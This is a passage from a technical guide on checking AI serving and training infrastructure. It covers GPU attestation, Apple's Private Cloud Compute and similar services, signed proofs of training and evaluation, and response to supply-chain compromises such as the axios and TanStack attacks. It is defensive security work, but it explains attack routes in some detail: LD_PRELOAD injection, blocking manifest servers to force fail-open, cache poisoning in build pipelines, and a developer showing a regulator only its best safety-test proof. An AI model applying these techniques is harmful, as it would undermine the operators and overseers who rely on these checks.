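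An older driver may also rule out a mode that the hardware supports. For example, the release notes for driver 580.65.06 list the B200 only with a single GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA's documentation can also lag behind its software. It describes one result field as a check that accepts only Ampere and Hopper GPUs, but a Blackwell GPU passes that check in Intel's sample.

A company that owns its server may not need confidential computing. On supported GPUs, NVIDIA's current software can collect and check GPU evidence without it. This can reveal altered or outdated firmware, but there is no confidential virtual machine to link the GPU to the host, so a dishonest host could still present another GPU's report as its own.

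Consumer cards don't have this form of remote attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a card by small differences in its memory timing, without special hardware or a key from the manufacturer. This could show that a customer is still using the same card, but it doesn't list the card's firmware for comparison with a manifest.

#### AMD, Google and other makers

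There is less public evidence for other makers. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* called NVIDIA's technology the only one of its kind for accelerators that was reaching the market on a large scale. Other makers may have caught up since.

AMD's SEV-TIO and Intel's TDX Connect are designed to let a confidential virtual machine check and accept an attached device. Both build on TDISP, an industry standard for PCI Express devices, and on SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs and network cards use to report measurements. In principle, a verifier could use the same procedure for any accelerator that supports these standards and whose maker publishes reference values. A company considering AMD's Instinct accelerators should ask AMD whether the exact model supports the standards and has published reference values.

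Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and uses remote attestation when a user's device connects. This protects users of Google's service, but a company that rents TPUs for its own model would need its own way to get the chips' measurements and reference values.

Gu and colleagues also point to research on Graphcore's IPUs and on neural processing units (NPUs), which researchers have had more freedom to modify than commercial GPUs. An operator can do little with a research design until a manufacturer builds it into a product, issues certificates for the devices, and publishes a new manifest with every firmware release.

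## Letting outside users check a service they do not run

Suppose a clinic wants to send medical records to the company's eight-GPU server. The server could pass every check described so far while the company deceives the clinic, because the company writes the manifest, signs it and runs the machine. The company could build a second image that keeps a copy of each request, sign a manifest for it, and start it on one server for one customer. Remote attestation would correctly report that the server was running an approved image.

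Two measures make this harder. The company can enter the digest of every image in a public log, where it can't remove an entry unnoticed. The clinic's software can then refuse to send data to any server whose measurement isn't in the log. Apple has described a large service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in unusual detail. PCC handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

### How a phone checks a PCC server

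Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a design that restricts what a server can run, with the aim that even staff with administrative access can't read a user's request. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple can't protect the data as it does in iMessage, where the servers only pass on encrypted messages.

The original servers use Apple's own chips, including the Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also have. Every program a server runs must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The server can't compile code at run time, whereas the example server does this whenever it needs a new GPU kernel. The model's files have the same integrity protection as the code. Apple also left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging,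 so an administrator has no ordinary way to log in and look at a request.

When a user makes a request, the check goes roughly like this:

1. The phone asks Apple's load balancer for servers and gets back a small group that are likely to be free.
2. It checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and the server's signed measurements.
3. It checks that a release in Apple's transparency log has the same measurements.
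4. It encrypts the request, and then encrypts the request's key only for the servers that have passed.
5. It sends the request through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

A server with an unlisted image never gets a usable key. Even if Apple's network delivered the request there, the server couldn't read it.

The load balancer can route a request by the model it needs but not by who sent it, because the phone gets access to the service with a single-use credential that Apple can't link to a person. An insider who wanted one politician's requests therefore couldn't steer them to one altered server. The insider would have to put the altered image on many servers and enter it in the log, where anybody could find it.

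#### Gaps in the check

Apple runs the log itself. Researchers can check whether the log is consistent, but as with Rekor, they also have to compare copies to catch an operator who shows different logs to different people.

Apple has committed to publishing each software image within 90 days of its log entry, or when the relevant software update becomes available, if that is sooner. Phones check for the log entry but not the published image, so a malicious release could handle requests for up to three months before anyone outside Apple had the binaries. The release would still leave a permanent log entry, and researchers would notice if no matching image ever appeared.

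The refusal also depends on the phone's own software, which Apple writes and could update to weaken the check. This would be riskier than quietly altering a server, because the altered code would be on customers' phones, where researchers can study it. But most owners can't examine their phone's software and have to trust Apple not to do this.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduces a Virtual Research Environment for Macs with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. A researcher can use it to list the releases in the log, download their binaries, start a release in a virtual machine, and modify or debug it. The ordinary programs are the same as on a real server, but Apple had to adapt the boot process and the kernel. The environment uses demonstration models, so tests in it don't show how the production model behaves.

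Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any privileges the attacker chooses, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the measurements don't cover.

Apple has also released source code for some components, under a limited-use licence. They include the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, the code that creates and validates a server's signed measurements, and the filter that keeps user data out of server logs. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that PCC has no reproducible build, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs on the servers. This is a fair criticism of the source code, but researchers can still compare the binaries with the log and study the binaries themselves. But understanding a program from its machine code takes much longer, and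 subtle flaws are easier to miss.

In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze suggests another way to tie source code to a measured binary, which is to publish the source with a container that holds the exact build tools. deeglaze argues that this can work even when the build isn't reproducible. If the digests don't match, though, an outsider needs other trustworthy evidence of which build produced the running copy.

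Some behaviour may depend on more than the image. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of the contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide from July 2026. That copy lists a chapter on settings and downloaded assets that can change a server's behaviour between restarts, and another on servers that check other servers on the phone's behalf. A researcher has to examine the settings and assets, and also the servers that do the checking, because a phone that relies on their checks depends on their code being right.

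Outside reviews of PCC have so far been of limited help on such questions. Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access in 2024 but did not include their findings when it opened the research tools to everyone. Apple has also commissioned SOC 3 reports, for which an independent auditor examines whether Apple's controls over PCC worked throughout a given period. These reports cover procedures, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether a particular binary has a flaw. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that Apple's custom, proprietary software would make outside audits significantly more complex. It added that testers can't settle every claim by querying a model. To confirm that a developer has removed certain data from a model, for instance, they have to examine the code that removed it.

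### PCC on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, which put Apple in much the same position as the clinic. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential computing mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. These servers handle the most demanding requests, such as those where the model uses tools.

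Apple doesn't rely on the confidential virtual machine alone, because somebody who controls the host might bypass its protections. The firmware and the host's operating system therefore follow the same publication rules as the software inside the virtual machine. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware Google uses for PCC. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple tracks these components itself rather than depending on Google's remote attestation.

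For any component that could leak user data, the measurements must rest on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. An attacker who obtained one vendor's signing key, for instance by physically attacking a processor, would still need to defeat a root of trust from another vendor. The encryption keys are in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads requests doesn't directly expose them.

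Apple wrote in June that it would phase in these protections over the summer. It promised to publish all the binaries and to let researchers use live servers in a research mode. Early users of the preview therefore couldn't assume they had all the protections of the original service.

### Meta, Google and Prem

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential virtual machines. According to Meta's description, quoted by sysdesign-wiki, the app compares a server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party, and Meta will publish the virtual machine's image. Having a third party keep the ledger makes it harder for Meta to show one user a different version, but it doesn't help if the measurements leave something out. Trail of Bits audited the service before launch and found that the virtual machine loaded environment variables from a file that the measurement didn't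 cover. An insider could have used `LD_PRELOAD` to add code without changing the measurement. Meta fixed the flaw.

The security firm NCC Group assessed Google's Private AI Compute in 2025 and found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, and several problems in the remote attestation code. NCC Group concluded overall that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing user data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. Google could narrow that exception by listing every production image in a public log and having users' devices reject any image not listed there.

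Smaller companies offer similar checks on rented hardware. Prem says that its service collects evidence from AMD or Intel processors and from NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, and that the user's browser verifies it without an intermediary. The user's device generates the nonce. But browsers normally download a web page's code each time they open it, so if the checking code comes from Prem's own site, Prem could change the check and the server together. Users could avoid this by keeping a reviewed copy of the checking program. They would also need to know what code the digest in the report stands for, which can't be learned from the report alone, even if it is valid and comes from genuine hardware.

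| Service | What is listed | Who keeps the log | Who can rebuild the image | Independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple chips | Measurements of all server code | Apple | Nobody outside Apple, though the binaries are public | SOC 3 audits of controls |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Server code, and hardware in a separate ledger | Apple | Nobody outside Apple; binaries promised | Research access promised |
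| Private Processing | Measurements of the virtual machine | A third party | Unclear; binary promised | Trail of Bits found flaws before launch |
| Private AI Compute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | NCC Group found a timing leak and remote attestation problems |
| Prem | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) ranks services by whether the operator, a third party, or the wider community reviews them. On that scale, PCC's published binaries reach the community level, but the parts of its source code that only Apple can read are at the operator level.

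### Proofs about training and evaluation

A log of server images covers the code that answers a request. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model, or whether the model that passed a safety test is the one on the servers. Two research prototypes produce signed records of these steps without revealing the data or the weights.

Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas for training jobs that one company runs on another's behalf. A program running alongside the job hashes every dataset, setting and model that enters or leaves it, and records what the job did with them. A key generated inside the isolated environment signs the record. Each record includes the digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning and data preparation and notice a missing step.

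Atlas keeps these records in an extended version of Rekor, along with the reference values for models, datasets and software. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that whoever runs this service keeps the values accurate, and they expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such services. If a vendor runs the service for its own models, outsiders still have to take the vendor's word that the values are accurate. Atlas doesn't verify the GPU. In preliminary tests, which fine-tuned a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results, it added less than 8% to training time.

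Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, include the GPU. Their prototype runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 and can produce several kinds of proof:

| Claim | Digests in the signed record |
|---|---|
| This training run produced this model | Dataset, architecture, settings, tokenizer and finished model |
| This model got this score | Model, tokenizer, test data and score |
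| This model gave this answer | Model, tokenizer, question and answer |

Each record also contains evidence from the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA supply the reference values for the hardware and its firmware, and a trusted authority supplies those for datasets and models. For a public test, that authority could be the organisation that publishes the questions. A regulator could compare the model's digest in a test record with the one in an answer record to confirm that the developer serves the model it tested.

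Large datasets stay on a disk that the host controls, so PAL\*M hashes the records as the job reads them. Like Sentry, it uses a hash that doesn't depend on the reading order. It hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime. With a prime of 97 and invented hashes for two records, A and B, the calculation looks like this:

```
correct:  h(A,1) × h(B,2) =  5 × 7  mod 97 = 35
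swapped:  h(B,1) × h(A,2) = 11 × 13 mod 97 = 46
```

The job can read position 2 before position 1 and still get 35, but the result changes if the host swaps the two records on the disk. The prototype uses SHA-256 and a 2,048-bit prime.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead of common operations below 11%, but they give the extra time as a share of the total. Compared with the same job without a proof, some of the increases are larger:

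| Task | Without proof | With proof | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single-prompt test, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Preparing 1% of a book dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

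The training, fine-tuning, MMLU and data-preparation figures are for data that stays on disk. When the data fitted into protected memory, the proof for GPT-2 added only about three seconds to a run of nearly seven hours. A single prompt is slow to prove because the system has to hash the whole 15 GB model for one answer. All the times without a proof already include the overhead of running in a TDX virtual machine.

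No developer appears to have published such a proof for a frontier training run, or to have used one to support a commitment to a regulator. The prototypes aren't ready for that. The GPT-2 test model has 124 million weights and trained on one GPU, while a frontier run uses thousands. Both teams leave distributed training to future work. PAL\*M's partial hashes can be combined across servers, but Chantasantitam and colleagues say that corrupted servers and more complex verification need further study. They also cite a 2025 report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs on confidential virtual machines as evidence of commercial interest, but that report covers inference, not training.

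A developer with a working system could still choose which proofs to show. It could test a model ten times and give the regulator a valid proof of only the best score. To prevent this, the regulator would have to start the test itself or require a record of every run. The regulator would also have to decide whether the test measures anything useful, because that can't be determined from a digest.

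### Whether one expert is enough

Hardly any iPhone owners will ever read the software behind a PCC digest. The phone confirms that the software is on Apple's list, but this doesn't tell the owner whether the software copies every request. The usual reply is that one expert can examine a release for everyone, because every phone relies on the same list.

In 2024 a single engineer exposed a backdoor in xz after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. He could investigate because he had the software on his own machine. Outsiders cannot do this with a cloud service unless the operator publishes its software images.

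It was also a lucky find. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting a well-hidden flaw. If 20 people review the release independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With two reviewers, it is under 10%. The real chances are probably lower, because people who use the same tools tend to miss the same flaws. Bounties attract more reviewers, and source code makes each of them more effective. deeglaze gives the example of a component that goes from version 1.0 to 1.1 without a change in its security version number. The new digest shows that something changed, but an expert needs the source to easily tell what changed and whether it matters.

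The reply is therefore convincing for crude tampering, such as a release that saves every prompt, but much weaker for a small, carefully planted flaw. It also depends on the expert getting the image in time. Under PCC's 90-day limit, the expert may discover the problem after millions of people have used the release. The log would then prevent Apple from denying that it had approved the software, but users' data would already have been disclosed.

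A business customer can ask for more than a phone owner can. Before sending any records, the clinic could have a reviewer examine one image and set its software to accept only that image's digest. The software would then refuse any new version, even one with a valid log entry, until the reviewer had examined the changes. In the meantime, the company would have to keep running the old version, with any security flaws that the new one fixes.

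## Acting when a manifest is missing, out of date or does not match

The clinic's software gets a clear answer, because a server's digest either equals the reviewed one or doesn't. The company's own checks are often less tidy. A Python package has no provenance statement, a manifest expires during a network fault, or a GPU fails after a harmless repair. If the checking program reports all of these as "failed", staff will soon reach for the same quick fix every time. The program should report them separately, because they need different responses:

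| Result | First response | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| No manifest has ever existed | Use a substitute and record which one | Counting the item as checked |
| The manifest is unreachable or has expired | Keep approved software running, install nothing new | Turning the check off |
| Earlier releases had a statement and this one doesn't | Refuse the release until someone finds out why | Treating it like a package that never had one |
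| Values differ and a known harmless cause fits | Save the evidence, apply the fix, check again | Exempting that value on every machine |
| Values differ and no known cause fits | Isolate the machine | Restarting it to see if the error goes away |

### When no manifest exists

Most files on PyPI still have no provenance statement. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year included one. It gives no separate figure for AI packages, but the company can calculate the share for its own dependencies by looking up every file in its lock file.

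Studies that count packages instead of uploads get very different results. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, measured adoption in PyPI, npm and two other registries and found rates from 2.0 to 6.6% of packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that 40% of the PyPI packages in his samples had a statement on at least one release. He sampled only packages with regular releases, which probably explains much of the gap.

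According to Nicole Harris, who works on PyPI's design, a missing statement leaves a file's origin unverified but doesn't necessarily mean that the release is malicious. Pogorelec, who reports her comment, suggests looking at the maintainers' history, the release pattern and the repository's activity. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, adds another warning sign, a package with no matching release on GitHub. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 had no matching release, and neither did the malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests that an attacker hijacked the same month.

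These are only hints. The company can get firmer protection from five substitutes for a manifest:

| Substitute | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the digest on first use | A different file under the same name later | Malware in the first copy |
| Rebuilding from source | Code added during the build or upload | Malicious code in the source itself |
| Comparing independent mirrors | A file altered on one mirror, or on its way from it | A file that was malicious when PyPI received it |
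| Delaying new releases | An attack that others discover during the delay | An attack that stays hidden for longer |
| Isolating the component | Nothing, though it limits the damage | The malware's presence |

#### Recording and rebuilding

The company's lock file already records digests. The engineer should take the first copy of a package from a release that has been public for some weeks.

Rebuilding a package from source gives stronger evidence but often fails. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that uses only public information to look for the right source commit, build the package with standard tools and compare the result with the published file. For PyPI packages without a provenance statement, it completed 49.1% of its attempts, and 64.6% of the completed rebuilds matched, or about 32% of all attempts. The study had already excluded packages with no link to a public repository.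 Wheels with compiled code, which include most GPU libraries, matched far less often than pure Python ones.

A failed match is weak evidence of tampering. The most common cause in the study was a different version of a build tool. For example, the developers of the tidesurf package used version 3.2.3 of the Cython compiler, the rebuild used 3.2.6, and the two produced different C files. A provenance statement doesn't solve this, because it identifies the source commit but not every tool. On the same set of PyPI packages, using the statements raised the share of successful matches by only 3.6 percentage points.

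Some of the matches are also inexact, because at its most lenient level the program ignores differences in certain metadata files, including the one that lists a wheel's dependencies. The axios attacker added one malicious dependency without changing the library's source code. An engineer who uses a lenient comparison should therefore compare the dependency lists separately.

The company can save some work by using OSS Rebuild, a Google project that rebuilds popular packages and signs the results. But in Solarin and colleagues' test, OSS Rebuild verified only 26 of 100 PyPI packages that it supports, while their own program verified 66.

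#### Mirrors, delays and isolation

Comparing a file across mirrors is useful only if the mirrors got it independently. If PyPI serves a malicious wheel, ten mirrors that copy PyPI every hour will all have it within an hour. A mirror that stopped updating last month is more useful, because its old copy can show that somebody has since changed the file.

Delays work well against known attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases on npm and PyPI, 41 in total. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay 40. The sample can't include undiscovered attacks, so the true success rate must be lower. PyPI's records support a delay of several days. In 2025 its staff dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but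 a few took up to four days. These times don't include how long it took someone to notice and report the malware.

OpenAI was among the companies exposed to the axios attack. According to the blog Adventures in Nodeland, OpenAI traced the problem to a build job that used a movable tag instead of a fixed commit and set no minimum age for new packages.

The age limit that pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, puts on new versions needs testing before anyone relies on it. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says that pnpm doesn't install versions less than a day old by default. Santos-Grueiro found that, under this default, pnpm will still install one if no older version fits the request. The limit is strict only when the user sets it explicitly.

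Isolation can keep data out of malware's reach and block malware from sending data out, but it does not detect the malware. On Linux, the axios malware was a small script that downloaded its payload from the attacker's server. A build machine that could reach only the company's package mirror would have run the script but received no payload.

For an ordinary package without a statement, a week's delay and a recorded digest are a sensible minimum. Rebuilding takes more effort, so the company should reserve it for the few packages that run next to the model's weights or the signing keys.

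### When the manifest cannot be fetched or has expired

Suppose the eight-GPU server restarts at night and can't reach the machine that distributes manifests. It can refuse to start the model (fail closed), start it without the check (fail open), or check its software against a cached copy of the last manifest it verified.

| Choice | Effect of an ordinary outage | What an attacker gains by blocking the connection |
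|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | The model stays offline until the connection returns | A way to shut the service down |
| Fail open | None | A way to run altered software unchecked |
| Cached copy | None until the copy becomes too old | Time in which the server doesn't learn of a newer manifest |

Failing open, which means running the software even when its manifest cannot be checked, is the worst choice for anything valuable. An intruder who has altered the server's files can then get them to run by unplugging a cable or overloading the machine that serves the manifests, without stealing a signing key.

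A cached manifest involves the same trade-off as a long expiry date. Its maximum acceptable age is the longest time the company could tolerate running software it has withdrawn.

Different actions on the same server can follow different rules:

- The server refuses to install or start any software that it hasn't run before.
- It may restart software that it already ran, using a cached manifest for up to seven days.
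- If the model is already running, it keeps running, and the server alerts the staff.
- The key service refuses to release the key for a private model unless two people approve an exception in writing.

Some data is safer to cache than other data. For confidential virtual machines with AMD processors, Google Cloud keeps a copy of the processor's certificate on the virtual machine instead of fetching it from AMD each time. This carries little risk because AMD's signature on the certificate can still be checked. Cached revocation data is riskier because it may not list a recently stolen key.

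Failing closed can also lock out the company itself. After a power cut, every server in a cluster needs a manifest at about the same time. If the machine that distributes manifests also has to fetch one before it starts, nothing in the cluster will start. That machine should boot using a signed copy of its manifest on its own disk, and the engineer should test this by shutting down and restarting the whole cluster once before it has any customers.

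When a manifest expires, the server cannot distinguish between a new one that nobody has signed yet and one that an attacker is holding back. An engineer can find out which it is by checking the signing machine directly over another network. If there is a newer manifest there, a fault or an attacker between the two machines is keeping it from the server. If there isn't, the signers should review the old manifest and sign a new one. Extending the expiry limit on the server or turning back its clock would also clear the error, but would leave the server open to a freeze attack.

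### When provenance disappears

An attacker must control a well-run project's build workflow to forge its provenance statement. An attacker who has only a stolen token or account can instead publish files without a statement, which works wherever the installer accepts such files.

The axios attacker did this. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) shows from npm's public records that version 1.14.0 came from the project's GitHub workflow through trusted publishing. The attacker published version 1.14.1 directly from a maintainer's account, and its record listed no trusted publisher. Anyone could have compared the two records, but npm had no check that rejected the new version for its missing provenance (VentureBeat, 2026).

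A rule that provenance may not disappear between releases closes this gap. pnpm has offered one since November 2025 through the setting `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, which users have to turn on. With it on, pnpm ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, then those with a provenance statement, then those with neither, and refuses any version that ranks below an earlier release.

Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to the 41 malicious releases. It flagged 17, including both malicious versions of axios. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such evidence, including LiteLLM in March 2026, so nothing was missing. In a wider count of npm packages that attackers had taken over, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the rule to use.

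Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers could have passed the rule with 15 of the 17 flagged releases by adding their own evidence, in most cases a valid provenance statement from a repository they controlled. The rule should therefore also require provenance from the same repository as before.

Its cost comes from releases that lose their provenance for innocent reasons. aube's *Trust policy downgrades*, the documentation of another installer with this rule, lists several:

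- A maintainer publishes a release by hand.
- A shortcut in the release process skips the job that creates the statement.
- The project automates its old and new version lines differently.

With the rule on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 of these cases, the rule blocked version 6.3.1 of the semver package, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023 for an older version line. Among recently updated packages, 7.6% of installations failed.

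The remedy is to review the exact version and exempt only that one. Exempting the whole package is quicker but dangerous. The axios maintainers published version 0.30.3 without provenance, and a company that then exempted all of axios would later have accepted the attacker's version, 0.30.4.

pip has no equivalent setting, and PyPI only shows a warning on its website. The company can apply the rule on the import machine that checks files before they enter its cluster. For each package, that machine would store the repository and the strongest evidence so far, and hold back any release with less. This shouldn't create much work. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages that had published stable releases with a statement, 19 later published one without it, over a period of almost two and a half years.

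If the server's startup script verifies a model only when it finds a `model.sig` file, an intruder can turn off the check by deleting that file. The company's manifest should list which items must have a signature, so that a missing signature counts as a failure.

Registries could block some of these attacks at upload. npm has a setting that lets a project refuse uploads made with a token. It would have blocked the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that came from hijacked accounts, because whoever controls the account can change the setting.

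### When values differ for a harmless reason

Repairing a GPU can change its measurements. On some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, a diagnostic program can permanently turn off a faulty channel in the high-bandwidth memory by setting fuses in the chip, which avoids sending the GPU back. According to NVIDIA, this repair alters the measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognize the new values as legitimate. A genuine, repaired GPU then fails with the same kind of mismatch error as one with altered firmware.

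In its advisory, NVIDIA recommends a newer driver and tells customers to show the advisory to their security teams. The advisory's title covers drivers up to 550.90.12, but its list of affected versions also includes 550.113, so the engineer should check the installed driver against the version that contains the fix.

Google Cloud lists another known fault, in which a GPU fails its check because of a mismatch in measurement record 9. Restarting the virtual machine from inside its operating system doesn't help, but stopping it completely and starting it again does. Google gives no cause but says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

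Both remedies can destroy evidence. A new driver loads new firmware onto the GPU, which would overwrite any altered firmware that the old driver had loaded. A full stop clears the virtual machine's memory, and the cloud provider may start it again on a different physical GPU. The check would then pass, and nobody could tell whether the first failure had been real. The company can avoid this by working in a fixed order:

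1. Take the server out of service and save the GPU's signed report, the nonce, the driver version and the RIMs used for the comparison.
2. Compare these details with the known fault. For the memory repair, this includes looking in the maintenance records for a repair to that particular GPU.
3. Apply the vendor's remedy to this server only.
4. Repeat the check with a new nonce. If it fails again, treat the mismatch as real.

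An exception for record 9 is safer if it covers only one GPU and one driver version and expires after a few weeks. Telling the verifier to ignore record 9 from now on would stop the alarms, but an intruder could then change whatever the record measures on any GPU in the cluster without being detected.

### What eight alarms a month do to a team

Consider a hypothetical cluster of 8,000 GPUs in 1,000 servers, and suppose that 0.1% of the GPUs have a harmless mismatch each month:

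`8,000 × 0.001 = 8 alarms a month, or 96 a year`

Suppose also that real tampering happens once every two years. Staff would then deal with 192 harmless alarms for each real one. An engineer who closed every alarm without looking would be right 99.5% of the time but would miss the real tampering. Many people would start closing alarms this way after the first 50 or so.

Eight alarms a month are manageable. At three hours each, they take 24 hours of work. If each alarm puts an eight-GPU server out of service for a day, the cluster loses 64 of its 240,000 GPU-days a month, or about 0.03%. The disruption is greater when one training run uses the whole cluster, because each alarm may then stop the run and send it back to its last checkpoint.

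The company can reduce the number of alarms that need investigation by installing the fixed driver everywhere and having software compare each alarm with the list of known faults. If the list explains six of eight alarms, an engineer can investigate the other two thoroughly. The software should still save the evidence for all eight in case the list is wrong.

If harmless alarms occur independently, five or more should fall on the same day only about once in 300 years. A cluster that size therefore almost certainly has a common cause. It may be a driver update from the night before, but someone should find out before closing any of the alarms.

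To keep staff alert, the company can plant a mismatch on one server every few months and measure how long the team takes to isolate the server.

### After a real mismatch

Once the company has ruled out the known harmless causes, it should assume that an intruder took control of the machine and may still control it.

**Isolating the machine** means the scheduler stops sending it work, the network blocks all its traffic except a connection for investigators, and the key service refuses its requests. The machine should stay switched on, because turning it off erases any malware that exists only in memory.

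Investigators need to preserve the signed measurements, the event log, the manifest that the verifier used and a copy of the unexpected file, and store them where the affected accounts can't delete them. This is urgent because evidence can disappear quickly. Datadog Security Labs reports that the axios malware deleted its own installation script and replaced a configuration file with a clean copy, so anyone who later inspected the package's directory would have seen nothing wrong. npm removed the malicious versions and their public records after about three hours. The attacker also used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete two early warnings from other users. A company whose mirror keeps every file it has served would still have the original package.

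Collecting evidence from a confidential virtual machine is harder because the host can't read its encrypted memory. Investigators have to work from inside the machine, with tools the company put into the image beforehand.

**The search for all copies of the file should use its digest, not its version number.** It should cover container images, build caches, developers' laptops and machines that had the file last week but no longer do. Searching disks isn't enough for malware that removes its own traces. Datadog also gives the address of the attacker's server to look for in network logs, and the digests of the programs the malware downloaded. If a service accepts new versions automatically, Datadog recommends also searching for the last good version, because the inventory may not yet show what is installed.

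**Rebuild from a known good manifest.** Deleting the malicious file leaves behind anything else the intruder installed. The company should wipe the machine and reinstall the approved image, starting with the build machines, because everything they have produced since the intrusion is suspect. Model checkpoints that an affected training server has written since then are also suspect. A checkpoint from before the intrusion is usable if its digest still matches a record on another machine. If a GPU still reports the wrong firmware after a reinstallation, the company should remove it and contact NVIDIA.

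The company has to replace every password, token and key that the machine could read, even if nobody has seen an attacker use them. A crash in the logs doesn't prove that nothing leaked. On Linux, a bug made the main axios malware crash inside containers, but only after it had sent the attacker a list of the files in several directories.

The company should start cancelling the old credentials as soon as the machine is isolated, and should put new ones only on rebuilt machines, where the malware can't read them. People can easily issue a new key and forget to cancel the old one, as LiteLLM's unrevoked key showed in October 2026. The company should also give at least two people the power to revoke any account, including each other's. The first axios maintainer to respond couldn't remove the hijacked account's access because that account had higher permissions than his own, so he had to ask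 npm to step in.

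## Detecting false manifests that pass verification

A mismatch gives the staff something to investigate. A false manifest doesn't, because its signature is valid and every file on the server matches it, even though one of the listed files is malicious. Which other checks can still expose the attack depends on what the attacker controls:

| What the attacker controls | Checks that wrongly pass | Checks that could still succeed |
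|---|---|---|
| A file on a server or mirror | None | Comparing digests |
| The key that signs the manifest | Signature and digests | A second required signature, or an alert from a transparency log |
| The build pipeline | Signature, digests and usually the provenance statement | Rebuilding elsewhere from the public source |
| The source code | Signature, digests, provenance statement and rebuild | Code review and tests of what the program does |
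| The hardware that reports measurements | Remote attestation | Evidence from another vendor's chip, and control over who can touch the server |

If an intruder replaces a wheel on the company's mirror, pip compares the wheel's hash with the one in the lock file and stops the installation when they differ. To get the wheel installed, the intruder must also change the hash in the lock file, and the servers accept a new hash only with a valid signature.

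### Stolen signing keys

A thief who has the only signing key can sign a false manifest, and the servers will install whatever it lists. Requiring signatures from two of three offline keys prevents this if the keys are kept in different places. A transparency log helps only if the servers reject any manifest without a log entry, because otherwise the thief can keep the false manifest out of the log.

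Expiry dates do not always stop stolen signing keys from working. In 2022, hackers who had broken into NVIDIA released two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys, and others soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working.

Some keys are also very hard to replace. A 2023 leak from the computer maker MSI included private keys for Intel's Boot Guard on many MSI products. Boot Guard compares the firmware's signing key with a digest permanently set in the machine's hardware, so MSI couldn't switch to a new key on machines it had already sold. Before buying a server, the company should ask the server's maker what would happen after such a leak.

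### TanStack: malicious code inside a genuine release

An attacker inside the build pipeline doesn't need to steal a long-lived key, because the pipeline signs whatever it builds. TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications, is the clearest example. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions across 42 of its npm packages, all with valid provenance statements. SLSA's account of the attack has three steps:

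1. The attackers opened a pull request, which is a proposed change from their own copy of the code. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such proposals with the privileges of the main repository.
2. That code put altered packages into a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, the altered packages ran inside it, took its identity token from memory and published directly to npm. This bypassed the workflow's own conditions for publishing.

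The provenance statements correctly listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, `TanStack/router` as the repository, and `release.yml` on the main branch as the workflow. The strict rule that would have rejected Red Hat's malicious packages in June for coming from a temporary branch would have accepted TanStack's.

#### What SLSA promised

The SLSA project argues that the attack broke none of its standard's guarantees. npm's built-in provenance meets only SLSA build level 2, which doesn't require the build service to isolate builds from one another.

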